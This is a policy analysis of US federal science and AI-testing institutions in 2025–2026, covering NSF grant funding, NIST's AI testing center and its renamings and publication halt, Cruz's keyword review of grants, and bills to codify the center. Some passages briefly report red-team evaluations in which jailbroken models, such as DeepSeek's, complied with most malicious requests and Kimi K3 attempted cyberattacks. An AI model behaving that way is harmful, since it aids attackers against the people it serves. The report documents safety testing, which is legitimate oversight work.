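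Noam Ross of Grant Witness told AIP that the contrast between NSF and NIH shows how much the restrictions in appropriations bills matter. NSF's experience is consistent with his view, since the agency ignored the 5 percent limit on directorate cuts, which was not in the spending law itself.

### Multi-year awards paid up front

The Senate committee's Democrats expected the 2026 budget to support nearly 10,000 new competitive awards. NSF made 6,218 new awards, the fewest since the early 1980s, down from 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024. AIMBE (2026), a biomedical engineering institute, reproduces NSF's own count for 2025, which is slightly lower at 8,377.

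Part of the decline came from a change in how NSF pays for grants. It used to fund many multi-year grants in annual installments, each from that year's budget. Under Trump, it has moved to committing the full cost upfront and has also paid off older grants early.

Suppose a program has $9 million a year and makes three-year awards worth $300,000 a year. Under the old system, it can start ten awards every year and pay installments on twenty older ones. If it switches to paying for each new award in full up front, it still owes $6 million on the older awards in the first year, and the remaining $3 million covers three new ones. It can afford six new awards in the second year and ten in the third. If the program instead pays off all its older awards in the first year, it can make no new awards that year but returns to ten in the second.

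Up-front payment should therefore cause a sharp but temporary drop in new awards, and 2025 looks like the start of one. NSF committed about $8.17 billion that year, nearly the same as in 2024, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* excerpted in Briefly's *Science*. But it made about a fifth fewer awards, and the number of new grants paid in installments fell from about 2,600 to 1,100.

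Graduate fellowships show the same fall and recovery more clearly. Grant Witness (2026) found that in 2025 NSF committed 2.3 times as much money per fellowship as before and cut the number of fellowships from 2,300 to 1,500. According to AIP, the number rose to nearly 2,600 by April 2026, although Trump had requested enough money for only about 800.

The number of NSF research awards fell by another 28 percent in 2026, this time mainly because NSF held back money. NSF committed $6.4 billion that year, which would have paid for around 6,700 awards at the 2025 average of about $960,000 each. The decrease in funding therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop in awards. This estimate is rough because NSF was also paying off older grants, but *Nature* identified the same main cause.

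NSF reasonably argues that longer and larger awards reduce paperwork for researchers. An award paid in full also no longer depends on next year's appropriation, though NSF can still terminate it and keep whatever the university has not drawn. But these awards disadvantage people who do not yet have a grant, and a young field such as AI safety probably has many of them. Paying up front also leaves later budgets with fewer old commitments, so a new government has more money to redirect.

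### The fiscal 2027 bills

Trump's 2027 request repeated most of the cuts Congress had just rejected. NSF would make 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 in 2025 on the narrower count used in the request. Its computing directorate would lose 63 percent of its funding. Besides its regular budget, NSF would receive $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker.

The House Appropriations Committee approved a 20 percent cut to NSF in May 2026. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate committee did not publish its draft until November 12, when it proposed a modest increase. The two committees were about as far apart the year before, and the final figure was much closer to the Senate's, which could happen again.

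The stopgap law keeps NSF and NIST at 2026 funding levels until December 11. It passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). The law also bars OMB from implementing its proposed grant rule while the stopgap lasts. The Senate's full-year drafts contain no such ban, as the Stand Up for Science Foundation points out, so OMB could implement the rule once a full-year law replaces the stopgap. The Senate committee did object to NSF's breach of the 5 percent limit and told the agency to publish funding opportunities on time.

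NSF has had no confirmed director since April 2025, and its acting head is leaving at the end of 2026. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, opposed Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, and cancelled a committee vote in November. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) predicts that the decision will pass to the next Senate, which Democrats will lead. Whoever runs the agency will have until the end of September 2027 to commit the money left over from 2026.

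## The US AI Safety Institute and its two successors

The Trump administration wants to increase the budget of NIST's center for testing advanced AI models, so money has not been the center's main problem under Trump. But in 2026 the center lost two directors, and orders from the administration took away much of its freedom to publish.

### Creation without a statute

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that directed NIST to write guidelines and tests for the most capable AI models. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST. Congress passed no law to create the institute, so a later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024, but that did not oblige the government to keep it after that year.

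The institute had no power over AI companies, so it depended on their cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and a company could release a model regardless of what the testers found.

Early access matters because testers can't reliably learn what a model can do from its public version. A public chatbot will normally refuse to help with a cyberattack, which shows that its safeguards worked on that attempt, but not how capable the model would be if somebody got around them. Developers therefore often give the center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

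In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, published joint evaluations of two American companies' models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The evaluations tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

### The first renaming

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The institute continued, because NIST's ordinary powers allow it to study how to measure AI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who had been recently hired or promoted and had little protection against dismissal. The institute was barely a year old, so a large share of its staff probably fell into that group and could have lost their jobs even if the government had no policy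 on AI. In the end, NIST dismissed far fewer people.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would now focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and oppose foreign rules that might burden American companies.

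This remit was narrower in some ways and broader in others, though people usually describe it as simply narrower. The 2024 evaluations had already concentrated on biology and hacking, so the core of the testing program fitted the new remit fairly well. The center lost its broader brief on safety, including work on AI-generated fakes. NIST had already removed "AI safety" from the tasks it set for its consortium of outside researchers. The center gained responsibility for studying foreign competitors, and Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. That role is slightly at odds with testing the same companies' products.

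Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the center was also to test American models for national security risks together with their developers, look for weaknesses in foreign models, and help other agencies build evaluations. It was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". This wording, which Khanna (2026) quotes in a letter to Lutnick, left officials free to withhold the results.

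The center's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, followed this plan closely. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models did. The result on malicious requests is an ordinary safety finding that the institute could have published under Biden. The result on party narratives reflects the new remit, although it comes close to the research on false content that NSF had stopped funding that spring.

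### April and May 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. Burns was out within days, and accounts of how it happened differ. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

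The outcome is the same in both versions, but the first is more troubling for the center's future. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so many of the people who know how to test them have worked at one of those companies. If a quarrel between the White House and a company rules out that company's former employees, the center has fewer people to choose from, and the excluded group could change with every administration.

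Under Fall, the center at first seemed to be growing. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on May 1 and announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first.

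Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. The link first led to an error message and later to the center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) notes that the department gave no explanation. The agreements apparently stayed in force.

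### The halt on public reports

Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that put other agencies in charge of judging how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must build a classified process for measuring those abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

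A pause on all public reviews goes well beyond hacking, where there is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker choose a model and show companies which tests to prepare for. The pause also contradicts the administration's budget request from two months earlier, in which it asked Congress for money to publish evaluations of advanced models. A week after the *Journal*'s report, NIST's budget office presented the same request to outsiders, and its slide on the center listed testing, research and the analysis of Chinese models, but not publication. The slides are brief, so the omission may mean nothing.

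Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, may have been the first lawmaker to object publicly. In a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He supported a role for the NSA but argued that open findings help the private researchers and companies who also test models. He cited the DeepSeek evaluations, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

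The halt was partial. On July 23, the center and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which evaluated a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test measured whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2 percent, while the leading American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

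This evaluation differed from the ones the administration had paused in two ways that might explain why it was published. AISI was a partner and could presumably have published the results on its own. The model evaluated was also Chinese and did much worse than its American rivals. An administration that published only results like that would give the public a skewed picture, even if every number were correct.

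Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, raised a different omission in August. He wrote that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had expressly given it that task. Because the administration itself had ordered this work, a simple partisan explanation is less convincing, and a general preference for secrecy or disorganization is more convincing.

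### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on July 20, three months after taking the job. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head of the center and was still doing both jobs in November.

Khanna first writes in the letter that Fall resigned, but later asks Lutnick why the White House "ousted" both Burns and Fall, citing public reporting. The evidence for a dismissal is much stronger for Burns. The official explanation for Fall's departure is plausible, although the May announcement had presented Fall simply as the center's director.

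The center had little influence that summer, even while it had a director. The administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the center apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. The decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the result.

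### The second renaming and the White House

On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day, NIST edited its old web page about AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By early November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything, so the new name doesn't describe most of what the center tests.

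This renaming probably matters less than Lutnick's in 2025, which came with a new remit. The second seems to have followed from a vocabulary rule that applied to every agency. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that not all agencies had complied. The change does make the center's work and budget harder to follow, since a search for its current name misses nearly everything it did before the fall of 2026.

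In early October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the four-member group. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the government's work on AI. Trump's stated aim was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). That aim is about competition and leaves unclear how the Force relates to the center's testing.

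On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. Two anonymous sources are fairly weak evidence, but their account is consistent with events in April and June, when the White House reportedly decided who could not run the center and what it could not publish.

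### The center's budget

Congress has not changed the center's basic funding much. It capped that funding at $10 million in fiscal 2024 and again in 2026, when it provided $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The 2026 figures come from a letter to House appropriators by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more money for NIST.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount for the center | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
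| 2026 | Appropriation | Up to $10 million | ARI |
| 2026 | NIST's baseline for its 2027 request | $11.0 million | Gates and Szakal |
| 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | About $15 million | Transformer |
| 2027 | President's request | $28.0 million | Gates and Szakal |
| 2027 | House committee | No separate figure ($725.4 million for all NIST laboratories) | Gates and Szakal |
| 2027 | Senate committee | No separate figure ($1.1 billion for all of NIST) | Committee Republicans' summary |

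The loan is $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of money that federal agencies can borrow from to upgrade their systems. It raises the center's spending by half for two years, but a manager can't safely hire permanent staff on it. The 2027 request would be a much bigger change. (NIST's budget office puts it at $28 million, $1 million more than the House Science Committee's briefing paper.)

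NIST might struggle to provide that increase even if Congress agrees to it. The House committee's figure for NIST's laboratories is close to Trump's request but $118.5 million below the 2026 level. According to Gates and Szakal, the request would give the center $17 million more while shrinking the laboratories around it. If Congress adopts the House figure, NIST would have to cut other measurement work to fund the center's growth, and its managers would have to defend that choice to everyone who lost money. A larger total, such as the Senate's, would make the choice easier. A separate House bill to make the center permanent would authorize at most $20 million, well short of the request.

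Comparisons with Britain depend on which American budget figure one uses. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, using the $10 million appropriation. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the center's, apparently using $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the center. By either figure, the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models, as it did under Biden.

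### Prominence and political pressure

Critics of the White House arrangement worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should carry out this sort of policy. Supporters think closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

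The strongest argument for closeness to the White House is that it could give the center more prominence. During the dispute over Anthropic's models, the center had the technical knowledge but too little access to the people who made the decision. A director with regular access to the White House could at least show them test results. Britain shows that an institute can have this access and still make its findings public. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI's results still appear in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models.

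The argument about money is weaker. The request for $28 million went to Congress in April, months before the Associated Press reported the new arrangement, so the center did not need an informal reporting line to get the White House's support. The president's support also has limited value in a budget fight, since Congress had just given NSF more than twice what Trump wanted. Senators who fear politicized results could become less willing to pay for them.

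The known interference so far concerns the center's leadership and publications, and there is no public example of officials changing a test result. But when officials routinely suppress results, readers outside government have trouble telling whether any have also been falsified, because they cannot check unpublished evaluations.

Formal distance from the White House had not protected the center either. It was an ordinary part of NIST when Burns lost the job and when the public reports stopped. On August 19, the Commerce Department weakened its policy on scientific integrity, one of the few written protections its scientists had. The revised policy dropped commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The previous version had explicitly banned political interference. That letter and one from the office of Ron Wyden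 (2026), a Democratic senator, are mainly about the Census Bureau, but the policy covers all of the department's agencies, and Wyden names NIST among those at risk.

The critics therefore have the better of the argument. 

An informal arrangement has no published terms, so Congress cannot see what the White House may ask for, and the center's staff have no rule to cite if they want to refuse. A written right to publish would do more for the center's credibility than its position within the government.

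### What survived

The center's technical work changed less than its public presentation. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research much as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety, though the center's name no longer included the word "safety". The Associated Press reports that other staff have left but does not say how many. The center is small enough that it can lose an entire specialty if a few people resign.

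The company agreements also survived, and their number has grown from two to five. They remain voluntary. The renegotiated terms follow the Trump administration's priorities and allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force on AI and national security that the center has run since 2024. As a result, the government probably knows more about dangerous AI abilities than it did under Biden, while the public sees less.

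The center has published very little since June 2026, so it has become hard for outsiders to judge how good its testing is. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the center found. AISI has more people and may have done more testing. The center may also have shared its findings confidentially with the companies or other agencies.

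NIST's budget office lists the center's tasks for 2027 as cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. The list does not include models that deceive their testers or act against their developers' wishes, a central concern of alignment research. The center's staff could still study those problems under the broad heading of securing commercial AI, but only if their managers allowed it.

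## How AI safety acquired a party label, and the rewording of research

AI safety became a partisan term in the United States largely because of the subjects officials grouped with it. Under Biden, NIST listed safety alongside "responsible AI" and fairness, and Republicans who objected to government work on fairness and false content came to distrust the whole group. In their 2024 platform, quoted by The National, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas on the development of this technology."

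Labels affect funding because a new administration can find grants it dislikes by searching their descriptions for keywords. NSF makes thousands of awards each year, and reading the descriptions would take weeks, while a keyword search takes minutes.

### Ted Cruz's list of 3,483 awards

On October 9, 2024, a month before the presidential election, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF for Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. They claimed that 3,483 awards, worth more than $2.05 billion, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives" on class struggle. That was more than a tenth of the awards NSF had made since Biden took office.

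The staff downloaded award descriptions from the government's public spending database and wrote a program to search them for 699 words and phrases. They then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Awards left |
|---|---|
| All NSF awards, January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Description contains a keyword | 29,099 |
| Description contains more than one keyword | 25,981 |
| A second formula confirms a DEI phrase, such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
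| More than one keyword or phrase remains | 6,580 |
| Staff remove awards that use words with several meanings, such as "black" in "black holes" | 3,514 |
| Staff review 1,461 awards individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

The keywords were so broad that 90 percent of all NSF awards contained at least one. They included "status", "barrier", "female" and "clean energy". None referred to AI safety, but several are ordinary terms in machine learning, where "biases" are numbers that a neural network learns and a classifier "discriminates" between categories. An abstract on making image recognition more reliable could match two keywords without mentioning people, although the later stages might have removed it.

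Cruz's list of 699 terms did not include "misinformation" either, so NSF went beyond the list when it decided in April 2025 to stop funding research on misinformation.

### Wrongly flagged grants

Cruz released the full database on February 11, 2025, which let other people check it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* describes the simplest check. The blogger read the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen awards and judged 40 to be "woke", 20 borderline and 40 not woke. These are one person's judgments, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But even if only about 30% of the awards were not woke, Cruz's staff would have wrongly flagged around a thousand.

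The committee's reviewers had rejected only 2 percent of the awards they examined. They looked at every award above $1 million, and large awards may be more likely to involve diversity programs, so the two samples are not quite comparable. Still, a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the reviewers used a much looser definition or read very quickly.

Most of the mistakes happened because researchers had added a sentence to an otherwise technical abstract, promising that the project would reach women or minority students. One flagged project studied how attackers could exploit small devices that run without batteries, and how to stop them. Research on AI robustness deals with similar problems. The project's abstract ended with a plan to "promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through outreach to schools.

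ProPublica had an AI model assess all of the roughly 3,500 descriptions, and reporters then read many of the full summaries. They found a $470,000 study of mint plants that was apparently listed because of the words "diversify" and "female", and a project on disease sensors that used "POC" to mean "point of care". Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist at Rice University, had a flood-control grant whose description included "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity". NSF, not Boyer, had written that passage, for the whole program during Trump's first term, and it appears in more than two dozen other awards on the list.

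Cruz's own state had 257 of the flagged awards, worth more than $150 million, according to Undark (2025).

The list called $2 billion of research into question, yet one person could have sorted it properly in less than a working week. The blogger read 100 abstracts in an hour, and at that rate all 3,483 would have taken about 35 hours.

### NSF's keyword review

When Cruz released the database, he asked for "significant scrutiny" of the awards in it. NSF was then using a similar list of keywords to check its grants against Trump's orders on diversity, according to ProPublica. The similarity doesn't prove that NSF worked from Cruz's list, since an agency told to find diversity grants would probably have chosen many of the same words.

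NSF also rewrote its own public material. According to a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats, it took down a statement committing it to expand opportunities in science for people of all backgrounds and removed an online archive of its older documents. Without the archive, outsiders had more trouble telling what the agency had changed.

The staff report went to NSF's director with a letter dated April 17, 2025, from the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. In it, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) asked NSF to protect its system of expert review and to be open about the review of existing grants. NSF began cancelling grants on April 18.

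### The NIST consortium's agreement and name

NIST also changed its wording in early March 2025, when it sent a revised research agreement to the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had founded the consortium, a group of more than 280 organizations, in 2023 to help it develop ways to measure AI systems. According to Biometric Update, the new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the members' objectives and added "reducing ideological bias".

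These agreements set the terms for joint work with NIST and are not grants, so the rewording did not directly cost anyone money. But it showed several hundred organizations what sort of work the government now wanted. Whitford (2025) pointed out in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST had long guarded a reputation for being apolitical, which a directive about ideology put at risk.

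On May 29, 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. When announcing the change, NIST (2026) warned existing members that they might have to sign amendments reflecting the group's "refocused direction".

In 2023, NIST listed 17 areas of expertise it wanted from members, according to the copy the American Economic Association republished. The list on NIST's web page inviting new members, as updated in October 2026, has 11.

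| Change from 2023 to 2026 | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| Dropped | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses); human-AI teaming; socio-technical methods |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept, with "AI" changed to "super intelligence" | Measurement; governance; design and development; deployment; explainability and interpretability |
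| Kept unchanged | Data and its documentation; testing and evaluation; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |

Interpretability, a central part of technical safety research, is still included. Red teaming is no longer a heading, but "security vulnerabilities" covers some of the same work. Fairness and the study of how AI systems affect society have no obvious replacement.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

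The phrase "super intelligence" on NIST's page comes from Trump's September 2026 order on vocabulary, which covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Existing statutes, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology, including spam filters.

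For now, the order doesn't change who can receive research money, but it could if Congress rewrites the definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiley's lawyers expect the proposals to touch the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards and AI research at NSF and the Department of Energy. A definition limited to the most advanced systems could exclude a lot of ordinary AI research from those programs, while changing only the term would have very little effect.

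Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella found that half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their descriptions.

The new term, "super intelligence," is especially awkward for safety researchers, who reserve it for hypothetical future systems. Trump uses it as praise, but Jason Blazakis points out in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the researchers who worry most about AI use it for something that could cause human extinction. A federal program in "super intelligence safety" could now mean either research on controlling machines far smarter than people or routine tests of a chatbot that answers tax questions.

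The name has become a test of loyalty. Trump called people who refuse to use it "THE ENEMY!" California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term from 2027, except for models that are close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

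### Changes in research and changes in description

Cruz's staff measured how the language of grants changed over time. By their count, DEI awards were 0.29 percent of grants that started in 2021 and 27 percent of those that started in early 2024. If the blogger's results held in every year, the true figure for early 2024 would be about 11 percent, or 16 percent with the borderline cases, which would still be a very large increase.

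The 2021 figure looks too low. A 2010 law already required applicants to explain how their projects would benefit society, and Congress had told NSF in 1998 to emphasize groups that had not fully participated in science, so NSF must have had more than a handful of such awards in 2021. The spending database may have held shorter descriptions for older grants, in which case part of the increase would be due to longer descriptions.

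The outreach sentences create a similar problem for anyone who compares grants from before and after January 2025. A computer scientist who added a line about women in 2022 could delete it in 2026 and run the same experiments, yet a keyword count would show a dramatic change in what NSF funds. Finding out whether the research had changed would require comparing the projects' methods and results, which takes far longer than counting words.

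NSF's political science program is an older example of a program renamed under political pressure. In 2013 Congress barred NSF from funding political science unless its director certified that a project served national security or the economy. NSF cancelled the rest of that year's political science grant competition, and in 2019 it split the program into "Security and Preparedness" and "Accountable Institutions and Behavior". Cruz's staff cite this approvingly as a case of Congress restraining politicized research, and say the new programs have clearer objectives. The cancelled competition was a real loss of research, but the effect of the 2019 split is harder to judge because scholars could have proposed much the same studies under the new headings.

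The best evidence on AI comes from NIST's consortium. When NIST announced the consortium's new name, it said the group would continue some of its earlier work, and it restarted a task group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six task groups works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on the failings of language models, including bias and misinformation. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks, and NSF had cancelled university grants on the same subject. The consortium's work on misinformation has a different purpose, which is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

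The rewording seems to have mainly changed how people describe technical safety work. But work on fairness and false content shrank, except where a security agency had a use for it.

### The conservative objection and the reply

Cruz complained that Democrats had politicized science first. In 2021 Biden created a task force on scientific integrity, which told agencies in its report to put diversity considerations into "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". NSF then added a commitment to diversity to its integrity policy. In a statement released with the database and included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, Cruz argued that such initiatives had "eroded confidence in the scientific community".

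The outreach sentences partly support him, even though they also made his list so inaccurate. If a researcher working on ovarian cancer thinks a grant proposal needs a line about minority students, the incentives are flawed. The blogger who found the errors in the list thought so too, and blamed the Biden administration for encouraging the sentence and Republicans for treating it as grounds for cancellation.

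In AI, the objection was that "safety" had come to include policy on speech and equality. This was a fair description of some government documents. NIST's 2023 list of what consortium members might contribute put safety and fairness side by side, and the agency's risk guidance covered misinformation and diversity. A conservative who thought officials had used "misinformation" as an excuse to police opinions had some reason to worry about what they would do with "AI safety". In a July 2025 order, Trump barred agencies from buying AI models with partisan bias, defined to include DEI and critical race theory, according to Michigan Public (2025).

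Defenders of NSF reply that Congress wrote the requirement to consider society's needs years before Biden took office. Kim Lane Scheppele, a professor at Princeton, told ProPublica, "If anyone was 'woke,' it was Congress." This answers the charge that NSF had no authority, but it doesn't fully answer Cruz, because NSF lets applicants choose which benefit to describe and the law doesn't explain why so many chose the same one.

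The reply on AI is stronger. Brookings argues that a government which orders certain topics removed in the name of objectivity is imposing its own political control. Lawfare notes that a language model's answers reflect its training data, so anyone who wants to reduce bias needs to know where that data came from and how the developer tested the model. When the government adds "ideological bias" to a research agreement and deletes "fairness", it asks researchers to look for one kind of bias and stop looking for others.

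The objection also cannot justify everything that NIST removed. If the problem was that the term "AI safety" had come to cover fairness and speech, NIST could have removed those topics and kept the term for research on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Instead it deleted "AI safety" too.

### Where politicians cross party lines

Politicians disagree less about testing dangerous models than about the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, who removed the word from the US center's name as commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, as Fortune (2025) reports. In the summer of 2026, the Republican Ted Budd and the Democrat Ro Khanna both objected to the center's silence about its findings.

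Critics of the administration also disagree with one another about how much to restrict AI. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while Lieu complained that week about terminology. Giella reports that Trump, who promotes the technology, conceded a few days later that it "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

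## Bills to write the US center and public AI computing into law

The White House could redirect NIST's testing center in 2026 because the center exists only by executive decision and no statute sets out its duties. Members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills to write into law the center and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives university researchers time on powerful computers. Both programs grew out of Biden's executive order of October 2023 and survived when Trump revoked it. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

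### What a statute would change

If Congress establishes the center by statute, closing it will formally take another act of Congress. A statute can also fix the center's name, list what it must study and give it special hiring powers.

A commerce secretary who disliked the center could still leave its posts empty or withhold its reports unless the statute prohibited it. Under one House draft, the secretary would appoint the director (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That draft would therefore not have protected Collin Burns, who lost the director's job within days.

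A statute would not guarantee money either. Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026) wrongly describes a proposed $100 million a year for the center as a mandate "independent of annual appropriations uncertainty". The $100 million is an authorization, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Funding also does not require a statute, since Congress has funded both the center and the NAIRR without one. An authorization mainly helps a program's supporters in annual budget negotiations, because they can cite a sum that Congress has already endorsed.

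### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main bill for the center on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was 29–0. The bill would change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The new name would restore the initials CAISI, with "security" replacing "standards".

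The committee also added research subjects to the bill. House Science Committee Republicans list amendments on interpretability, on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The committee adopted all three by voice vote. Interpretability is not on the NIST budget office's list of the center's tasks for 2027, and a manager can drop a subject from a budget slide much more easily than from a statute. The interpretability amendment may therefore be the most useful part of the bill for alignment researchers.

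The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice what Congress allowed the center for 2026, but $8 million less than Trump requested for 2027. If appropriators provided 49 percent of the authorized amount, as they did for NSF in 2026, the center would get about $9.8 million a year, nearly the same as it gets now without a statute.

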